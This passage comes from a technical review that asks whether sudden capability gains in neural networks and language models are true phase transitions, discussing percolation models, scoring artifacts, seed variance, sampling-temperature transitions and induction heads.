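Lubana and colleagues then increased the number of descriptive properties. The network learned the grammar and the verb rules at the same point as before, but improved on descriptive sentences later. This is stronger evidence for the third condition than a coincidence in timing, because changing one structure affected only the abilities that depend on it.

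### Did the network go beyond the pairs it had seen?

Accuracy on descriptive rules eventually reached 30% to 35%, which Lubana and colleagues argue is too high to come from memorised pairs. The language has 900 × 1,800 = 1.62 million valid pairs. About a quarter of the training sentences are descriptive, so after 10,000 iterations the network has trained on about 320,000 of them. If memorising a pair takes four exposures, the network has memorised at most 80,000 pairs, or 5% of the valid ones. Adding 10% for lucky guesses gives 15%, about the accuracy they observed at that point. Even if the network had memorised every pair in its training data, the same formula would give only 15% + 10% = 25%.

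This ceiling applies if a tester picks valid pairs at random and checks whether the network has learned them. But the accuracy figures come from sentences the network generated itself, and a network that only repeated memorised pairs would score 100% on those.

A separate test gives better evidence of generalisation. Lubana and colleagues measured the probability the trained network assigned to different sentences. It assigned almost as high a probability to sentences with pairs drawn from all the valid ones as to sentences with pairs from the training data, and a much lower probability to sentences that broke the rules. The test sentences also included verbs, so the result does not isolate the descriptive rules, but it suggests that the network had learned something about the classes.

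### Percolation on a graph of pairs

Suppose the training data mention a student who eats, a student who jumps and a woman who eats. Since students and women both eat, a learner might infer that a woman can also jump. The percolation model represents such inferences as paths in a two-sided graph, with entities as nodes on one side, properties as nodes on the other, and an edge for each pair that appears in the training data. The path woman–eat–student–jump connects "woman" to "jump" even though the two never occurred together.

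Percolation theory studies how clusters of connected nodes merge as a graph gains edges. Let $|E|$ be the number of entities, $|K|$ the number of properties and $p$ the probability that any possible edge is present. If one follows an edge to a property, that property has on average about $p|E|$ other edges, each leading to an entity. Each of those entities has about $p|K|$ other edges, which lead to new properties. Two steps therefore turn one property into about $p^2|E||K|$ new ones. If this number is below 1, the search soon dies out and all the clusters are small. If it is above 1, the search can spread through a large part of the graph. The threshold is therefore

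$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}.$$

There are $|E||K|$ possible edges, so the graph has about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ edges at the threshold. With 100 entities and 100 properties, $p_c$ is 0.01, so a large cluster starts to form once about 100 of the 10,000 possible edges are present.

To see how fast it grows, let $c$ be the average number of edges per node in this example and $S$ the share of nodes in the largest cluster. A node is outside the cluster if none of its edges leads into it, which has a probability of about $e^{-cS}$. This gives

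$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

Like the magnet's equation, this equation always has zero as a solution and gains a positive solution when $c$ passes 1. In a very large graph, $S$ is 0 up to $c = 1$, then 0.18 at $c = 1.1$, 0.58 at $c = 1.5$ and 0.80 at $c = 2$. Therefore, with 200 edges, training would have covered only 2% of the pairs, but about 80% of the nodes would belong to one cluster and paths would connect about 63% of all pairs.

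The graph has a genuine phase transition. The control parameter is $p$ (or $c$), the order parameter is $S$, and the change in $S$ becomes singular as the number of nodes goes to infinity with $c$ fixed. The transition is continuous, and just above the threshold $S$ grows in proportion to $p - p_c$.

### Comparing the prediction with the network

Lubana and colleagues propose that the network starts to generalise when the graph of pairs it has seen passes the threshold. Since new sentences add edges at a roughly steady rate, this should happen after a number of iterations proportional to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. If $|E|$ stays fixed, the delay before the transition should grow in proportion to $|K|^{0.5}$.

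They trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties and plotted performance against the number of iterations divided by a power of $|K|$. If the power is right, the changes in the different curves should line up. These are the powers that worked best:

| Measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct properties in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
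| Accuracy in unscrambling | 1.5 | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Rank of the correct property in unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct sentence in unscrambling | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The measures closest to the descriptive rules fit the prediction, and they still fit after Lubana and colleagues changed the number of entities or classes. But the exponent of 0.5 is approximate, because the number of properties varied by a factor of only 2.6, for which 0.5 predicts only a 1.6-fold delay. The researchers also judged most of the fits by eye and sometimes rescaled the vertical axis as well.

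Accuracy in unscrambling does not fit. A different method, which located the bend in each curve, gave an exponent of 1.4, so the mismatch is probably real. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but they suspect that the network also needs time to learn how to unscramble, and that how long this takes depends on the language's complexity.

The mismatch also weakens the claim that these abilities appear together. If correct properties appear after a time proportional to $|K|^{0.5}$ and unscrambling after a time proportional to $|K|^{1.5}$, the ratio of the second time to the first grows in proportion to $|K|$. The two improvements would therefore occur further apart as the language grew, and they would not be simultaneous in the infinite limit.

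Another problem is that the change came much later than predicted. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,025 edges. The training data contain about 32 descriptive sentences per iteration, so the graph should reach the threshold near iteration 126, but the network's behaviour changed near iteration 10,000.

Counting a pair as an edge only after it has appeared several times in training would make the simple model's predicted time more accurate but its exponent less accurate. If four appearances are required, as in the memorisation estimate, the threshold moves to roughly iteration 7,300, which is much closer to the observed time. But in a language with more properties, the appearances are spread over more pairs, so each pair takes longer to reach four. The delay would then grow roughly as $|K|^{0.85}$, whereas the simple model's $|K|^{0.5}$ is about right.

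### Is the transition in the network or only in the graph?

So far, the percolation transition has been shown only in the graph. Lubana and colleagues did not measure the largest cluster in the neural network because they found it difficult to define what belonging to a cluster would mean there, so they used accuracy and probability as substitutes. The match in exponents concerns where the change happens, but a phase transition also requires the change to get sharper with size. They did not test whether the corner in the curve at the threshold becomes sharper as the number of entities and properties grows, as it should in percolation.

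The comparison also assumes that the network can follow paths of any length. If $D$ is a matrix with a 1 for every pair the network has seen and a 0 for every other pair, then the non-zero entries of

$$T^{(n)} = (DD^{\top})^n D$$

are the pairs that paths of at most $2n+1$ edges connect. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with percolation is exact only when $n$ is infinite. A two-layer transformer can probably combine only a few facts at a time. For any fixed $n$, the expected share of connected pairs rises smoothly with $p$, so the network could go through a crossover even though the graph has a phase transition.

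An exponent of 0.5 is also not unique to percolation. Lubana and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed to detect groups in a random network scales in the same way. The transformer might therefore sort words into classes statistically, without following paths from one pair to the next.

Training time complicates the interpretation, as it does for grokking, because each iteration brings new sentences and so adds both data and training. A better test would be to fix the set of pairs, train until performance stops improving, and then repeat this with more pairs and larger languages. Researchers could also compare unseen pairs from the same class that are connected by a path with those that are not. If the percolation model is right, the network should accept only the connected pairs.

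Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the exponents. Lubana and colleagues called their account "a qualitative theory" in an earlier workshop paper, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (2024), and that description still seems right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes percolation among its models of emergence, as a way that regularities in the data can create critical thresholds.

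It also describes a case in which the variety of the training data determines which kind of solution a network learns, and the infinite limit applies to the learner itself. A network with linear attention sees example inputs and outputs from a linear rule and has to apply the rule to a new input. The theory lets the length of each input, the number of examples in the prompt, the number of different rules in training and the number of training prompts all go to infinity at fixed relative rates. The network memorises the training rules if there are too few of them, but learns to work out new rules from the examples if there are enough. The model covers only this one simple task.

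### Abilities that combine several skills

Several abilities can also seem to appear suddenly because each one needs many skills at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They used artificial data to control how often different attributes occurred. The models' ability to combine attributes rose suddenly because it depended on the product of their abilities with each attribute. The models needed many more training steps to learn to combine rarer attributes.

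If a task requires ten skills and the model applies each correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $q^{10}$. That is 3% at $q = 0.7$, 35% at $q = 0.9$ and 90% at $q = 0.99$. The separate skills can therefore improve steadily while success on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs. Success on tasks that share skills would tend to climb at similar times. But $q^{10}$ is a smooth function of $q$ for a model of any size, so multiplication alone does not produce a phase transition.

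*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) applies a related idea to text. It also uses a random two-sided graph, but the nodes are skills and pieces of text, and an edge means that understanding the text requires the skill. A model is competent at a skill if it does well on random texts that require it, and the theory extends this definition to combinations of skills. The edges here depend on the texts, whereas those in the percolation model accumulate as the network sees more data.

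Two other theories do involve a large connected cluster of skills. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), an edge joins two learned skills if they occur in the same text. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can combine two skills if a path connects them. In the second theory, mixing subtasks of different difficulty can also hide a threshold, because the task's accuracy is then a weighted average of several curves and rises more smoothly than any of them. In both theories, as in the percolation model, the sharp transition is a property of the graph, and researchers have yet to find the corresponding transition in a neural network.

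### Skills learned one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. In this model, the network can learn each quantum abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly.

To see why, suppose that the network uses the $k$-th most common quantum with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After it has learned the first $n$ quanta, the avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones. If each missing quantum costs about the same whenever it is needed, their total contribution is roughly

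$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the network has to learn four times as many quanta to halve the avoidable loss. When $n$ is large, no single quantum changes the total loss much, but a benchmark that depends on one quantum could jump when the network learns it. Two benchmarks would improve together only if they shared a quantum or depended on quanta with similar frequencies.

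Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy data. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives both the smooth average and the rise of individual skills in a task built from many parity problems. A parity problem asks whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd or even. The model represents the skills as mutually orthogonal functions, so learning one gives no information about another. This makes the model solvable but leaves out the shared structure that Lubana and colleagues consider essential.

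*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model of discrete skills predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model in which the two rates are equal, and finds that this matches published results more closely, though not fully. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta model to training that repeats a limited set of texts. Repetition does not add new rare skills to the data, so both the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text limit how many quanta a model can learn.

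Even a single skill may develop less abruptly than it appears to. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features built up gradually before networks suddenly mastered a whole task, even though the networks saw their training data only once. Repetition in the data can also affect when a skill appears. *The emergence of sparse attention*, by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, studies this effect for a pattern in which each position in a transformer draws on only a few others.

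## Do sudden gains in large language models count as phase transitions?

The evidence so far does not show that sudden gains on benchmarks are phase transitions. Most of the debate has been about whether the gains are really sudden, which is a different question. Researchers have better evidence of a transition when users vary the "temperature" at which a language model generates text, but that transition has little to do with what the model can do.

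### The first jumps

The best-known example is three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), as described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The models' overall loss, however, fell smoothly with size. Language models mastered such sums long ago, but these figures shaped the debate about sudden gains.

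Three models are too few to show how steeply accuracy rose. The largest has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so accuracy could have jumped at 20 billion parameters or climbed steadily between the two sizes.

Researchers also suspected early on that sudden gains could result from how they scored the answers. Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and rated each task by how abruptly performance rose with scale. Some of the most abrupt rises disappeared when they gave partial credit.

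### Did the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this suspicion into a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$, just as for a task that needs ten skills. This chance is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.80, 0.35 when $p$ is 0.90 and 0.60 when $p$ is 0.95. Raising per-token accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%, therefore raises the exact-match rate by about 49 points.

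The same reasoning makes the jump in addition scores look much less sudden. If we assume, as a simplification, that every sum has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, then the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact-match accuracy rose by 21 points per tenfold increase in model size between the first two models and by 64 points per tenfold increase between the last two. Over the same intervals, the rise in per-digit accuracy slowed from 64 points per tenfold increase to 44.

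Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, and reported smooth improvement. They also used larger tests, because small ones can miss low success rates. If a model gets each token right with probability $p = 0.5$, it gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, and it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

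This shows that a sharp rise in exact matches doesn't require a sharp change in the model's predictions, but not that those predictions always improve smoothly. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for addition, because one missed carry can spoil several digits, and a model that learns to carry should improve on many digits together.

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one token away, although it is wrong by 7,000. The objection is fair, but numerical distance isn't obviously better. Forgetting the carry from the units gives 9714 and forgetting the carry from the tens gives 9624, so the same mistake would count ten times as heavily in the second case. A better measure would record whether the model adds each pair of digits and carries correctly.

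Some jumps also appear on measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already found sharp rises on such measures for modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French-English translation and conversion into phonetic script. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a strict threshold when they surveyed BIG-Bench for emergent tasks. They divided the range of a model family's scores by the median difference between successive models, and required a result above 100. As Berti and colleagues point out, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, yet most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

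Neither side's evidence can settle whether there is a phase transition. In a fixed field of $h = 0.1$, the magnet's magnetisation rises smoothly with $K$, passing through 0.61 at $K = 1$, which is a crossover. Suppose we record only whether the magnetisation exceeds 0.61. In a small magnet, the probability of a "yes" rises gradually with $K$. In a larger magnet, the fluctuations are smaller, so the probability rises more steeply, and in the infinite limit it becomes a step. An all-or-nothing score can therefore become sharper with size even when the system has no phase transition. Conversely, a smooth curve from a handful of models doesn't rule out a phase transition, since no finite system has a true singularity.

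### Thresholds in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve tasks at many points during training. When the training text, tokenization and architecture were held fixed, models with the same loss performed equally well, whatever their size.

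On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), scores stayed close to random guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. The thresholds remained when Du and colleagues scored MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the model's probabilities.

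This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every threshold. But on a simple reading, it counts against a phase transition in model size. If we treat the number of parameters as the system size and the loss as the control parameter, a phase transition should produce steeper curves for larger models. Du and colleagues found that the curves coincide, as they would in a crossover. This reading is rough, because the loss is an outcome of training and not something an experimenter sets, and the models' sizes differ by a factor of only 21.

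The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, with and without 20% English mixed in. The two versions predicted new text in the target language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no similar gain. The model trained without English lost almost all of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within the first 2,000 steps.

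Du and colleagues claimed equal performance only for models trained on the same text, and Elhady and colleagues changed the text. Berti and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they say that the two directly contradict each other. Elhady and colleagues' result does show that no universal loss threshold can exist for an ability.

Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to those in physics. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text and varied the proportion of biographies. Below a critical proportion, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Validation loss, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

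They explain it as a problem of limited capacity. A model does best by using its capacity where it reduces the loss most, and rare facts are not worth storing until the model has become good enough at predicting the rest of the text. If the avoidable loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$ with model size $M$, the frequency at which a fact becomes worth learning is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

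With $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, a model ten times as large would learn facts roughly 20 times as rare. Berti and colleagues report that this formula also held for Wikipedia facts in several families of open models.

Here the control parameter is a single number, and the theory predicts how the threshold moves with model size. To count as a phase transition, the step would also have to become sharper for larger models when plotted against $f/f_{\text{thres}}$, because the threshold could also move with model size in a crossover.

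### When identical training gives different results

Most benchmark curves rest on one training run per model size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to see how results vary between runs. In one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs for each network size, changing only the random seed.

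At many sizes, the scores fell into a low group and a high group. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs that scored above 20% generally rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. A researcher who followed a single seed across sizes could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

Doing only one run per model size can mislead. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. With one run at each size, a researcher has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. The jump would be real for those three models, but it would be equally likely to appear between the small and medium models or between the medium and large ones.

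The split appeared abruptly. The smallest networks all failed, and a high-scoring group appeared as soon as networks had three layers or two attention heads (parallel attention mechanisms) per layer. Networks with one layer failed however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each answer averaged over the answers, and the distribution of scores still had two peaks.

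They also ran a cheaper version of the experiment on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

- **5% MMLU questions:** most runs scored close to zero.
- **10%:** the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, where 25% is the score for random guessing.
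- **More than 20%:** all runs scored around or above the guessing level.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the guessing level in every run when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the data. The models in the low group failed to answer in multiple-choice format, so the split reflects learning the format more than knowledge. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, but not in the models' general training loss, whose distribution had a single peak.

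The third task was English grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules produce different questions. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, networks with three layers scored around 70%, and few of them followed either rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, which means they followed the grammatical rule, and some scored zero, which means they followed the word-order rule.

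### Are the two groups coexisting phases?

One would expect two separate peaks at a first-order transition, where two states can coexist. The grammar results even show a single peak splitting into two as the networks grow. But two peaks can also arise without a phase transition.

The single neuron that feeds its output back into itself is a counterexample. With $K = 1.1$ and random starting values, the outputs of many runs would form two clean peaks, at about 0.50 and −0.50, although the system has only one variable. Training runs can split in the same way if some start with weights closer to one solution and others start closer to another.

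The proportions of the two groups are also hard to interpret. In a magnet at equilibrium, they show which state has the lower free energy, but across training runs they show how often training finds each solution, and it may well find the worse one more often. Cui and colleagues encountered this problem with their solvable attention model.

A proper test would need to separate the control parameter from the system size. For Qwen2.5, the control parameter could be the share of MMLU questions in the training data. If there is a first-order transition, the range of mixtures that produces both groups should narrow as the model grows, and the gap between the groups should become emptier. Zhao and colleagues have some of the data for this test, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into two groups, at lower shares of MMLU questions. But two sizes are too few, and the larger model trained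 for five passes through the data, while the smaller one trained for only two.

For now, the safer interpretation is that training outcomes vary. This still matters for the debate about benchmarks, because it explains how a gradual change in the odds of each outcome can produce an abrupt curve.

Pooling many models can make sudden gains look gradual. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found gradual, sometimes wavy trends with no sharp transition on any benchmark. But if model families jump at different sizes, their average will still rise gradually. Sun and Wang's result therefore shows that there is no critical size common to all the models, but it doesn't show that abilities always develop gradually.

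### What would the control parameter be?

Krakauer and colleagues object that benchmark curves have no proper control parameter, because "scale" can mean billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both. A larger model is usually also trained on more text, and sometimes on different text.

This is a good criticism of the published curves, but it doesn't rule out phase transitions in language models. Heating water in a sealed pot changes temperature and pressure together, and the water can still cross a phase boundary. The experimenter has to record both. Developers could likewise decide in advance how the variables change together, such as by training every model on 20 tokens of text per parameter with the same architecture and mixture of sources, and then observe what happens as the models grow.

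Their second objection is that a model's outward behaviour cannot show that it has entered a new phase. They want evidence that the network has reorganised internally. They cite a more persuasive case from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks, which process images. These networks show double descent, where the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. At the peak between the two falls, the statistics of the learned weights also changed qualitatively.

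Krakauer and colleagues' second demand seems too strict for phase transitions. People measured the boiling point of water long before they knew about molecules, and bulk measurements such as density and magnetisation remain the usual evidence. A benchmark score may not be a good bulk measurement, because two networks can reach 80% by entirely different means, whereas a magnetisation of 0.8 describes how the spins are arranged. The demand makes more sense for abstraction, which by definition concerns the inside of the network.

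*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a definition that would repair the first problem. Anyone who claims emergence must state a sequence of models $M_s$, indexed by some size $s$, and an observable

$$A_s(\lambda) = \text{the average score of } M_s \text{ on tasks under condition } \lambda .$$

The choice of tasks and the scoring rule are part of the definition. An ability is a candidate for emergence if $A_s(\lambda)$ is smooth for every finite $s$ but approaches a curve that changes sharply at some critical value $\lambda_c$. Near that value, one would expect roughly

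$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big),$$

where $F$ is the same function for every size. The magnet's Binder cumulant obeys this formula, with $s = N$, $\lambda = K$ and $\nu = 2$.

For addition, $s$ could be the number of parameters and $\lambda$ the share of arithmetic in the training text. Researchers would train several models of each size on each mixture and check whether the curves sharpen and fall onto one function $F$. The three famous scores can't test the formula because there is only one for each model size and $\lambda$ doesn't vary.

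The definition is only an initial test, because the question "does the magnetisation exceed 0.61?" passes it even though the magnet in a fixed field has no phase transition. The monograph acknowledges this general danger and recommends using continuous scores, trying different prompts and reporting results separately for easy and hard questions before anyone accepts a claim.

The last of these checks can make a large difference. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These opposing trends can cancel out in the average. For example, if scores go from 70% to 60% to 90% on easy questions and from 20% to 30% to 60% on hard ones, the average of the two stays at 45% and then jumps to 75%, even though both scores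 changed at every step.

When Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks without worked examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. Some of the jumps with scale may therefore come from one general ability, learning from examples in the prompt, rather than from many separate abilities.

### Transitions in sampling temperature

Sampling temperature avoids the problem of a control parameter that changes several things at once. A language model gives every possible next token a probability $p_i$, and a program then picks one at random. At temperature $T$, the program uses probabilities proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T = 1$, the likelier one gets 99% at $T = 0.5$ and 75% at $T = 2$. The user can change $T$ without retraining the model or changing anything else.

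Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on English text. At low temperatures these models repeat themselves, and at high temperatures they produce nonsense. To measure the change, Nakaishi and colleagues generated 10,000 texts for most settings and labelled each word by its part of speech. The system size $N$ is the length of the text in labels, and their main observable is

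$$\tau = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right),$$

where $m$ is the share of proper nouns in a text. This is the susceptibility of the magnet, with labels in place of spins and an ensemble of texts in place of an ensemble of magnetic states.

If each label were independent and 10% were proper nouns, $\tau$ would be 0.09 for texts of any length. If instead half the texts kept repeating phrases with no proper nouns and the other half kept repeating phrases with 20% proper nouns, the average would still be 10%, but $\tau$ would be $0.01N$, which is 10 for a text of 1,000 labels and grows with length.

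In the smallest model they used, with 160 million parameters, $\tau$ levelled off as texts became longer when $T$ was above about 1, and grew in proportion to $N$ when $T was lower. At $T = 1$, the correlation between proper nouns at a distance $d$ fell slowly, roughly as $d^{-0.2}$, a power law of the kind physicists expect at a critical point. Results were similar for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for models of five other languages, and for an analysis that recorded only the positions of spaces.

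The repetitions below $T \approx 1$ were surprisingly varied. Nakaishi and colleagues measured how strongly proper nouns recurred at each frequency and found many peaks. The number of peaks grew in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a simple cycle would have a fixed number.

This is better evidence of a phase transition than any benchmark curve, because it includes a single control parameter, a clear system size and a susceptibility that grows with that size. Nakaishi and colleagues say that it establishes a phase transition, but the infinite limit is a problem. A language model can use only a limited stretch of preceding text, called its context window. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so a model that wrote far beyond its window would eventually stop repeating itself. The correlations would then die out and $\tau$ would stop growing. A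 true singularity therefore requires a family of models whose context windows grow with the text. For a single model, the repetition may last so long that the difference does not matter in practice, just as the magnetization of a large magnet almost never reverses.

Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language is at a critical point. Part of their evidence is that, at the end of training, the model fits real text best at $T = 1$. But training adjusts the model to predict real text at that temperature, so one would expect the best fit there whether or not the point is critical. The power laws are stronger evidence, though not conclusive. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports that power-law correlations can occur in artificial languages with a hierarchical grammar, with no apparent critical temperature.

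Other studies have put transitions at other temperatures. Bahamondes reported one at about 0.1 in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which Nakaishi and colleagues consider a separate phenomenon. Arnold and colleagues, in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), measured how quickly the distribution of a model's outputs changes with temperature and found peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. They suggest that the second peak is better described as a crossover. This second peak also appeared in a basic model that picks each word independently according to its overall frequency, so it doesn't require interaction between words.

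Temperature in a language model also works differently from physical temperature. In a magnet, temperature sets the probability of a whole arrangement of spins. A language model applies it to one token at a time and cannot go back, so it can choose a likely word that leads to an unlikely text. Arnold and colleagues point out that the average "energy" of the text can therefore rise as the temperature falls. The usual argument, based on a single free energy for the whole system, does not carry over directly.

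Even a real phase transition in temperature would be little evidence about a model's capabilities. Lowering $T$ changes how a program uses the model's probabilities but doesn't change what the model has learned. In the 160-million-parameter model, the growth of $\tau$ at low temperature also first appeared at about training step 128 of 143,000, less than 0.1% of the way through training. The varied repetitions came at around step 1,000. A transition that appears so early, and in such a small model, can't be the point at which the advanced abilities that people call emergent appear.

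Nakaishi and colleagues suggest one possible link to performance. Away from the critical temperature, generated text should resemble natural language only up to a certain length. If users knew how that length depends on temperature, they could judge how much text they can trust a model to write sensibly. The team has not yet measured this relationship for current models.

### Can anyone predict the jumps?

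Wei and colleagues made unpredictability part of their definition of emergence, but a phase transition doesn't have to be unpredictable. For example, physicists can calculate where the binary perceptron jumps to perfect generalisation. Successfully forecasting when abilities appear would therefore weaken the claim that they are emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, but it wouldn't show that they develop smoothly.

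Berti and colleagues review progress on several kinds of forecast. Hu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem a huge number of times to measure success rates far too small for an ordinary test. With this measure, improvement followed a regular trend that they could extend to larger models, though they tested it only up to 2.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted the loss from the amount of computation and then task scores from the loss, with relative errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

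Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They could use the size of this shift to estimate the threshold for models without the extra training, but only up to about four times the scale they had tested. They also found that better training data lowered the threshold, so a forecast for one model family may fail for another.

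Scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to forecast, and a second paper by Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) helps explain why. A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to both the correct choice and the wrong ones. The probability of the correct choice may rise steadily with scale while those of the wrong choices fluctuate, and each step in turning raw probabilities into a final score weakens the link with scale.

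There is little public evidence for the largest models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it did not disclose the method and said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Most forecasts with published methods are for much smaller models, so nobody outside the companies can say how well those methods would predict jumps in current models.

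One of the newest approaches examines the inside of a model rather than extrapolating from its scores. Li and colleagues (2025) followed the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Scores on mathematics, programming and other tests kept rising long after the training loss had levelled off. Meanwhile, the routes that different inputs took through the subnetworks became more alike, and two measures of this similarity correlated with test accuracy at above 0.97. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to be strongly correlated, so the result needs repeating on other models. The measures also track an improvement already under way in one model, and do not predict how large a model must be to gain an ability.

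## Do abrupt internal changes during training count?

Some abrupt changes during training reorganise a network internally, which a jump in a benchmark score can't show. These changes are better candidates for emergence than most benchmark results, but internal reorganisation isn't enough to make them phase transitions. Most of the best-documented cases come from networks of a single size, so they don't show whether the change would be sharper in larger networks.

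### Induction heads

An induction head relies on an earlier layer that has copied information from each token to the next. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later. The position of "Dursley" carries a record that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head attends to that position because the record matches the current token, and makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

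Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers at many points during training. To find induction heads, they gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's probability.

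"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the typical probability of the correct token was less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. This ratio rose to about 1.5 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a visible bump, the only stretch of training where the loss began to fall faster again.

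The models' predictions changed in ways consistent with copying earlier text. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

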